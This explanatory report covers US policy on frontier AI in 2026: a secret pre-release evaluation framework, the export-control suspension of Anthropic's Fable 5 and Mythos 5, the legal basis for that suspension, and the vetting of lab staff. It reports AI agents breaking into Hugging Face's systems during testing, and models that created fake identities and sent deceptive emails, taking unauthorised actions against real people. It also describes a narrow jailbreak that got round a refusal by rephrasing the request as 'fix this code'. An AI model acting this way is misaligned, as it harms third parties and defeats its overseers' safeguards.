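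The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This does not address Amodei's objection, which was about surveillance that existing law may allow. The memorandum also requires the defence secretary to revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

Other provisions resemble Nevo's plan for protecting labs. Agencies are to partner with companies to share intelligence about threats, stage attacks on systems in joint exercises, help vet staff, improve data centre security and prevent malicious distillation. A separate roadmap is to include computing facilities built to high security standards. But companies can decline the help, and the public text does not require them to reach a particular security level. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days.

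### The unpublished framework

Testing under the June 2 order began before its rules were ready. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

On August 4, three days after the order's deadline, the White House presented the framework to companies. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms came to review the current draft. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported two days later that those present had agreed to the arrangement. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies attended the discussion of the framework itself. The administration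 did not plan to publish the framework, so these companies could read and comment on the rules for reviewing their own products, while most of their competitors could not. It is not known whether their comments changed anything.

Everything publicly known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources and press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it does not clearly define either condition. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days. Officials asked them for versions as close to launch as possible, and people from several agencies will review them. The models are to stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and the developer's employees will have limited access.

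The framework appears to leave out models with published weights. This omission is hard to justify for the American companies that publish weights, although no American scheme could have made Alibaba or DeepSeek submit to review. Review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards after release, but nobody can recall published weights.

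Asking for nearly finished models also means officials may see them late. Companies use and test new models internally before they are ready to launch, and several accidents happened at that stage in 2026. In one incident involving an unreleased model, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. Meta and Anthropic disclosed break-ins during their own tests. A 30-day review shortly before launch would come after accidents of this kind. The reported limits on employees' access might reduce the danger during the review, but not before it.

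Government testing can cause harm. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, and it has since begun building stricter network controls. Britain published these findings, but outsiders cannot check whether the secure testing sites reportedly required by the American framework would prevent similar incidents.

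### Who may see the rules

The White House gave no clear public reason for withholding the framework, but there is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret. Tests of hacking ability can reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which attacks it fears. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train a model to score below the threshold. Ordinary classification rules allow this secrecy.

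This case for secrecy applies to only part of the framework. Officials could keep the test questions secret and, without helping hackers, publish which kinds of models are eligible, who conducts the review, how a company becomes a trusted partner and how a developer can dispute a decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable AI rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it.

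Smaller developers complain that they cannot tell whether their next model would qualify, whether they may submit it, or what they would have to do. They also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. But a company outside the framework avoids the delay and paperwork, which could help it catch up. The harm depends on whether buyers start to treat the review as a seal of quality. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing the eligibility rules.

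Dean Ball, the main drafter of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, is more worried about what the security agencies will do with their position. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 interview from shortly before he started work at OpenAI, he fears that intelligence agencies will test models the public has never heard of against standards that nobody may disclose. He compares a society to an information processing system, in which millions of people work out how to live with each new ability. He thinks that if a small circle of officials who know little about AI decides instead, mistakes become more likely and harder to notice. Richmond (2026), in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, reports Ball's estimate that about 15 people were improvising the policy.

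Ball believes that a government monopoly on frontier AI could have "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever is president. The June order falls far short of a monopoly, because companies can refuse and the government's period of exclusive access lasts at most 30 days. The trusted-partner stage, which has no time limit, could more plausibly lead to a monopoly. If officials could persuade companies to keep their best models in that stage indefinitely, the public would have only weaker ones.

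The NSA's mixed interests, already visible in the encryption disputes, strengthen Ball's argument. A model that finds software flaws is both a danger for the agency to manage and a tool it would like to have. Richmond notes that the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems for fiscal 2027, and that the line between regulator and customer can blur in such an organisation.

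Ball proposes spreading AI so widely that banks, universities and industries all have a stake in keeping it out of government control. OpenAI would profit from that, although it reportedly supported the May draft. Wide access also helps attackers, which is why Anthropic held Mythos back. The disagreement is about whether it is more dangerous for many people to have powerful models or for a few officials to control the best ones.

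RUSI objects to "securitisation", the term security scholars use for how an issue comes under the control of security officials. Somebody presents the issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures, and a small group then decides matters that would normally require public debate. RUSI sees signs of this in the classified threshold, in the replacement of "safety" with "security" in the name of Britain's testing institute, and in CAISI's turn towards national security. It accepts that frontier AI deserves attention from security agencies, but complains that they increasingly decide who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

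RUSI expects three results. It predicts that each company will negotiate its own terms with Washington, which will make it easier to pressure. It also expects countries without assured access to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones with published weights. Finally, it expects officials to focus too much on the most advanced closed models and neglect ordinary protections such as secure logins and defences against phishing. The first prediction has the best support, because Anthropic faced the Pentagon alone while its competitors kept largely quiet and sought their own deals. The evidence for the second is mixed. British companies announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model in 2026, but governments wanted their own AI industries long before the June order.

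Ordinary politics continued in some areas. Two courts reviewed the Pentagon's designation in public, and one rejected the national security claim. They could review it because Hegseth had used published statutes and issued a formal decision. A developer that disliked its treatment under the August framework would have much less to show a judge, since the rules are secret, participation is voluntary, and the June order creates no legally enforceable rights.

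### The European alternative

The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers over developers, but it sets them out in a published law. Article 91 lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, require access to it and bring in independent experts. A request for access must state its legal basis and reasons, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

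| | United States, June order and August framework | European Union, Articles 91 and 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | No, not without risking a fine |
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold | General-purpose models, as the Act defines them |
| When? | Before release to trusted partners | No fixed period before release |
| Who evaluates? | Officials from security and other agencies | The AI Office or independent experts |
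| Where are the rules? | Partly in a public order, partly in an unpublished framework | In the Act |

A developer in Europe has less freedom to refuse but can find out in advance what officials may demand and on what grounds. However, RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator and might use what it learns against them. CAISI has no regulatory power, which probably helped it reach agreements with five leading developers. The EU's code of practice for developers is also vague in places. It asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

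The United States could adopt published rules without copying Europe's compulsory approach. RUSI proposes that governments publish what triggers a review and what a "trusted" designation requires, even if the tests stay classified. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

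## June 2026: the export control order against Anthropic

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that made pre-release testing voluntary, the Commerce Department used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. The public could not use either model for 18 days. Commerce withdrew its demand before any court ruled on it, so its reading of export law remains untested.

### From launch to shutdown

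Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anyone could use Fable, which had safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations.

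Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before Fable's launch, American and British government testers, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

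At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

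Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Lutnick on a call that evening that the letter meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If that account is right, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the model from Americans as well.

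### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day over the next two weeks. On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions about his evidence and legal authority.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos, without a licence, to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable stayed under the original restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the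 right to change the list "at any time".

OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, although no public report describes a similar letter to OpenAI. The company said it had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

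On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. In return, Sobhan writes, Anthropic agreed to do three things:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for officials to ask;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick said he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Fable returned worldwide on July 1 with new classifiers, programs that screen requests. They blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic warned that for a while they would also divert some ordinary coding work to an older model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* adds that Anthropic promised to give the government access to models and safeguards before release.

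### The reported flaw

Lutnick justified the June 12 letter by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He gave no supporting facts. Officials and their allies supplied some later, mostly about a weakness in Fable's safeguards.

Rozenshtein summarises the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way round Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the model or take it down, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

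A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, from narrow ones, which work only in particular circumstances. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and that officials had described only a narrow one, and only orally. This jailbreak involved asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

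Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the researchers' paper and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In a statement that thezvi quotes, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they told it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that tested the repairs.

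An attacker could in theory misuse this by asking Fable to repair somebody else's software, comparing the old and new versions to see what had changed, and then writing an attack on the flaw. That takes more work than using Mythos, which is good at both finding and exploiting flaws. The government's best reply is that a harmless demonstration can still expose a broken safeguard, and that the next person to try might get something worse.

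Thezvi, who thinks there was no jailbreak, proposes an experiment to settle this. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found but that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 could not find. People who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit it, some using Fable with the reported technique and others using the two weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the technique would add nothing to what attackers already had. Lutnick offered no result of this kind.

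The public evidence supports Anthropic's account more than the government's, because a named expert who read the paper agrees with Anthropic. The 80 signatories' support is weaker evidence, since most of them had probably not seen the paper. Officials may have classified evidence that would change this assessment. The new classifiers do not show that the flaw was serious, because Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to accept stricter filters. It had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion.

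There is even less public evidence of diversion to a foreign military. Semafor reported that officials were worried about Mythos reaching a partner too closely linked to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. The Verge, as cited by thezvi, reported that this concern arose from a brief incident some weeks earlier. Nobody has publicly identified a Chinese or Russian military user who obtained either model.

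### Whether the order was political

The order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. Hegseth celebrated, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, objects that officials cleared Fable before launch and then shut it down within a day of a company's complaint.

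Other evidence points away from a vendetta. Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and they settled with Anthropic fairly quickly. The complaint reportedly came from Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious wish to see it punished, though accounts of Amazon's part conflict. A White House official told WIRED that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the Treasury Secretary about Fable's vulnerabilities, while the Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised broader concerns about frontier models.

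An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. If so, Lutnick may have turned to export law because persuasion had failed. That would explain why Anthropic got a letter with criminal penalties and OpenAI did not, even if no one wanted revenge. The evidence shows that the government treated the two companies differently, but not why.

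The evidence is clearer that the letter gave the government bargaining power. Anthropic had a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and only Lutnick could let it back on the market quickly. Within 18 days the company had promised to cooperate on future models, though no statute required it to.

### The law on emerging technologies

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce had never used before, according to an expert consulted by Reuters. The section has two stages, according to the text published by FindLaw.

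In the first stage, the president leads several departments in identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.

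In the second stage, Commerce sets controls on the technologies identified in the first. It may begin with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore allowed Commerce to act by private letter, but only for technologies already identified in the first stage.

No public record shows that Fable or Mythos had been through the review the statute requires. Both models had been out for only three days when the June 12 letter was sent, which is too short for public comment on them specifically. Commerce could argue that an earlier review had identified a broader category of AI that includes them, but it would have to produce that finding. House members asked about this directly in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Unless Commerce can point to such a review, the letter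 did not meet the statute's terms.

### The rule on military intelligence

Lutnick's second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" of an item if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea.

BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines military-intelligence end users and end uses narrowly. An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance body of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Another section covers civilian spy agencies. An end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain listed military items to support such a body, or building something into those items.

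Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. A GRU unit would want a tool that finds unknown flaws in American software. But breaking into a hospital's computers with an improvised script does not clearly involve a listed military item, and Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. He therefore did not connect the risk, though plausible, to the definition.

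BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for a supplier to the GRU, but it would also have applied to a Canadian hospital that wanted to use Fable to check its own software. The presumption may never have decided a case, because Commerce restored access by changing and then withdrawing its demand.

### Whether a model is "technology"

Both provisions apply only if the models are items that export law controls. Mayer Brown notes that information counts as technology under the EAR only if it is required for some other item, as a blueprint is for a turbine, but that Lutnick did not say what Fable and Mythos were required for.

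The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, well before AI models of this kind existed. The Biden-era control on weights did not specify whether a whole model was technology.

Commerce could define a "model" as only its weights and the code that runs them, but a control on those files would not cover ordinary customers, who don't receive them. Covering those customers would require a broader definition, which the regulations do not provide.

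Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might be able to rely on an exception for published software. Commerce would have trouble arguing that the exception fails because Anthropic has never let the public download Fable. If typing a question into Fable counts as receiving the model, then Anthropic had already given it to anyone who wanted it, which closely resembles publishing it. If it doesn't count, Anthropic had not exported the model to its users.

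### Whether remote access is an export

BIS had considered the export status of online computing three times before 2026. In its first opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that companies renting out computing power are not exporting anything, because they do not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer. The companies therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

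In the second opinion, described in a client alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011), BIS decided that a cloud provider was not making a deemed export when its foreign technicians handled customers' data while running the service.

The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), comes closest to the Anthropic case. It concerned customers who used someone else's software online without downloading it. A foreign user sent data to an American server and got processed data back, much as a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer. BIS found no export of software, even for encryption programs whose export it controlled. It added that there "may be export of technology in this context", which leaves room to control what the server sends back.

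These opinions do not bind BIS in every later case. The 2009 opinion depended on the facts its requester supplied, and none of the three concerned a program that can write new technical instructions. But according to Mayer Brown, industry has relied on them widely, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. If Commerce already had power over remote use, it had told companies the opposite for 17 years. The Remote Access Security Act was still pending in Congress that June.

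The 2009 opinion also mentions a narrower control on services. A different section of the EAR prohibits Americans from providing a service they know will directly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, even if the service involves no export. Because that section depends on what the provider knows about a particular customer, it would not have justified a ban on every foreign user of Fable.

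Some lawyers doubt that Lutnick's letter covered online use. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.) Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the actions that required a licence, which included sending the model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries and releasing it to a foreign person in America. Online use may not count as any of these, because the model stays on the server when somebody in London uses Fable.

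On that reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable running on American servers. But testing the argument would have risked prosecution over a distinction that Lutnick had apparently already rejected by phone, so the threat of penalties mattered more to the company than how well the order was drafted.

### A worldwide ban based on a few countries

Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person. The best defence of this is that people can hide their location and nationality online. A Russian officer, for example, could open an account through a front company in Canada. The regulation covers the risk of diversion, which usually happens through third countries. If Anthropic could not tell which Canadian customers were genuine, blocking only Russian addresses would have achieved little.

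That argument supports checks on customers better than it supports a universal ban. The regulation refers to "specific exports", which is hard to read as covering every transfer to every foreigner. In section 4817, Congress also told Commerce to consider restricted-country lists and likely users when setting the level of control on an emerging technology. Under the order, a Canadian researcher at Anthropic's head office, whom the company could identify, needed a licence on the same terms as an anonymous user in Moscow. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide reach "without precedent".

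The administration considered a narrower ban and rejected it. Britain's prime minister reportedly asked for an exemption for British people and companies. thezvi quotes an American official who told The Post that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical". About ten days later, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of more than 100 approved institutions. He could therefore separate some foreigners from others once he had a list of organisations he trusted, which makes it harder to argue that the original ban needed to be so broad.

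### When an answer is controlled technology

A separate argument could justify controls on some model outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that export rules depend on what information contains, regardless of who or what wrote it. If instructions for making a controlled part need a licence when an engineer emails them abroad, they also need one when a model writes them.

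Suppose a user asks an American company's model how to manufacture an advanced radar component, and the method of production is on the Commerce Department's control list. The company would have to work through four questions:

1. **Does the answer contain controlled information?** A general explanation of radar does not. Detailed steps required to produce this component probably do.
2. **Has somebody already published it?** If the model repeats a freely available manual, the answer falls outside the EAR. If it combines scattered facts into working instructions that nobody had published, the exclusion may not apply. Sending them to one user does not count as publishing them.
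3. **Who is the user, and where?** A Canadian in Canada may need no licence. For a South African in the United States, the same answer may be a deemed export. The company may be forbidden to send it to a Russian in Russia at all.
4. **Who is responsible?** Probably the company, since it runs the model and decides who may use it. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so a company does not automatically escape because a user tricked its model.

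The problem already exists on a small scale. The Law Reform Institute worked with a specialist in the ITAR, the stricter rules for weapons, to test public models from four leading American developers. They asked straightforward questions without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that the testers judged likely to be controlled in at least one category of weapons or military equipment. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so the test does not show whether they would work.

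A company cannot realistically answer these four questions for every reply. Classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and users can lie about their nationality. Blocking whole subjects would make the model much less useful to students and engineers, while Chinese developers' models would still answer questions on those subjects. Just Security therefore recommends that regulators concentrate on the most dangerous fields and accept that filters will sometimes fail.

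This theory avoids the dispute over remote access, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted two named models and did not identify any controlled answers. He would also have needed to explain why a danger in some answers justified blocking all of them. Rozenshtein thinks the only available reason was that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, which leads back to the disputed jailbreak. On the public evidence, the answers in that demonstration were poor examples of dangerous answers, because they were repairs to code whose flaws were either publicly known or planted by the testers.

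### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. It had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026).

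Legion argued that Lutnick had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions so that ideas can cross borders. Harvard Law Review describes this protection as a limit on the president's sanctions powers that the EAR lack, but section 4817(b)(4) of the Act bars Commerce from using the section Lutnick cited to control anything the sanctions exemption covers. If a court accepted that a model's answers are informational materials, Lutnick's first legal ground would fail for those answers, though the second might survive.

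No ruling on these arguments has become public. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the government a strong reason to ask for dismissal, since judges do not normally cancel an order that no longer exists. Legion could reply that Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the restrictions back, because courts sometimes let a case continue when the defendant has stopped the challenged conduct but could resume it. The encryption cases of the 1990s ended similarly, with the government issuing new rules before a final decision.

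### What a published rule would change

Lutnick based the withdrawal on the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. He did not concede that he had lacked authority on June 12. Just Security notes that any lab's next model could face the same treatment. Developers still do not know which abilities would trigger a letter, how serious a jailbreak has to be, or what evidence would get a restriction lifted. It is also unclear whether anything besides the threat of a new letter holds Anthropic to its promises.

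Commerce could answer some of these questions with a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary classification called 0Y521, which BIS uses to control items before adding them permanently to its list. BIS would describe the technical features of concern, and the control would apply to any developer whose model had them, so OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same test. A company could then check before launch whether its model was covered, instead of finding out three days later.

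A published rule would require months of public comment, and a company could train its model to fall just below a published threshold. Commerce could keep private letters for real emergencies if it had a general standard to apply in them. The House members asked whether Commerce planned to make a published rule, and when.

Even a well-drafted listing would not settle the dispute over remote access. BIS already controlled the encryption software discussed in its 2014 opinion, but still found that using it online was not an export of software. A rule that listed Fable would clearly cover emailing its weights to Toronto, but it would cover a person in Toronto asking it a question only if BIS abandoned its earlier opinions and defended the change in court, or if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

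## Mid-2026: whether AI lab staff can be vetted or cleared

Lutnick's June 12 letter briefly locked Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's newest models, but it did not settle how officials or companies should decide whom to trust with such models. AI companies can vet their own staff, and Anthropic says it does so strictly. The government can also clear some lab employees, but it clears almost only American citizens, and only people who need to see classified information, which most lab researchers do not.

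### When a researcher needs a clearance

A security clearance lets a person see government secrets, and a private lab's own research normally contains none. A researcher at the company whose model finds software flaws can train that model, test it and copy its weights without a clearance, even if officials consider the weights more dangerous than many classified documents.

AI lab staff usually need clearances because they work with the government, for example on a classified contract. Engineers without clearances can give the NSA their company's model to test against classified benchmarks, but they can't learn which tests it passed. Warnings about espionage can also be classified. If the NSA discovers that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of the engineers, it can give the full details only to a colleague with a clearance, or it can prepare an unclassified version.

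Some lab work already involves cleared people. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes an NSA-Anthropic arrangement in which cleared AI specialists help evaluate commercial models and make them more secure for government use. NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, could increase demand for such people. It orders officials to set up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government to help with national security problems. Small Wars Journal lists slow clearances among the obstacles. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), asks whether taking part in the reserve will become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

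A company cannot seek clearances for its staff on its own, because it first needs a facility clearance, which someone else must sponsor. The eCFR allows sponsorship before a contract is awarded if bidders must see classified information. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year and returns 67 percent as incomplete. The agency publishes no processing time, but Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months.

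### What the workforce figures measure

AI labs do not publish their employees' nationalities, so people who argue about foreign staff rely on figures for wider groups. Just Security cites CSET and the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the research group MacroPolo compiles from data on researchers who publish at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences. AI Frontiers uses another MacroPolo figure, for researchers in roughly the top fifth.

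| Figure | Group it describes | What it does not measure |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated | Leading AI researchers based in the United States, July 2023 | Citizenship; it includes naturalised Americans and Americans who studied abroad |
| 38% with an undergraduate education in China, up from 29% five years earlier | Authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, wherever they work | The staff of American labs, many of whom publish little |
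| Nearly 50% from China, judged by undergraduate degree | Top-tier AI researchers, in a chart published in April 2025 | Citizenship, or where these people work now |
| 72% working at American institutions | AI researchers educated in China | How many work at frontier labs and how many at universities or elsewhere |

None of these figures shows how many people a security rule would exclude, because the rules depend on legal status and the figures don't separate people by it. A Chinese-born researcher who has become an American citizen can hold a clearance and needs no deemed-export licence. One with a green card needs no licence either, but cannot get an ordinary clearance. One on a work visa cannot get an ordinary clearance and may also need a licence.

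### Barring foreign staff

The harshest option is to bar foreign employees of American labs from accessing frontier models. Administration officials suggested this, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

A ban would be simple to apply because a company could follow it using personnel records, without investigating anyone. It would also remove some of the people whom a foreign government could most easily pressure through relatives at home. But it would do nothing about Americans who sell secrets, and labs would lose many of the researchers who build their models. Some of those researchers might move to China, which recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has also approached leading researchers with no Chinese ties. They could then give Chinese labs the kind of knowledge the ban was meant to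 protect.

The government briefly tried this policy in June, but after two weeks Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos. The public still could not use Fable at that point.

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told the country's leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. This was not a formal ban, but people who travelled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and their contacts afterwards. A country whose labs employ mostly its own citizens can discourage travel without losing its workforce. American labs recruit worldwide, so a ban on foreign staff would do them much more harm.

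### Requiring full clearances

A clearance investigation goes deeper than a normal employer's check. AI Frontiers says investigators examine an applicant's criminal record and finances, may interview friends and relatives, and sometimes require a polygraph. This can take months or years. The wartime Manhattan Project is a precedent for vetting people on a large scale, although the government ran that project and owned its secrets. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds.

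Some people in the security field want AI staff to hold clearances. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, describes a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act that requires officials to write an "AI Security Playbook" covering the protection of model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions, among other subjects. ClearanceJobs argues that a secure AI programme needs cleared staff, but its main example is a hypothetical government programme. The argument is much weaker for a private lab doing unclassified work.

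In December 2026 the NSA was considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. The rules would also give the NSA a first look at significant findings in AI-assisted code-breaking. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

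The rules have a doubtful legal basis, because officials cannot ordinarily classify findings that belong to a private company. The NSA could try to bring the research under a government contract, or the companies could agree to the rules, as they did to the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees it.

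Companies that employ foreign cryptographers would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some of these cryptographers might lose access to their own results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign AI companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. This is a good argument against permanent secrecy but a weaker one against a temporary restriction, which would only have to last until users replaced the weak algorithms.

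The other source complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison exaggerates the damage, because Anthropic paused its cryptography research and not its work on better models. Requiring clearances for all frontier research would do far more damage, since it would stop most foreign staff from working and make many Americans wait for an investigation.

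### Vetting staff according to their access

Just Security recommends a less severe system, in which a lab vets employees according to how much harm they could do. The vetting would be part of a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades to employ foreigners without breaking the deemed-export rule. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

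AI labs would have to change the usual approach to information security. An aircraft maker can record who opened a stored blueprint, but an AI lab's internal model can write controlled instructions that nobody has stored. The lab would therefore need to record what its employees ask the model and what it answers. These records would discourage misuse and help the lab report violations.

Suppose the software-flaw company adopts such a plan. One of its product engineers works on the customer website and uses only the released model. The company checks the engineer's immigration status and whether they are on government lists of restricted people. Just Security expects this to be enough for most staff. A Chinese citizen on a work visa could do the job without a licence, as long as it involved no controlled technology.

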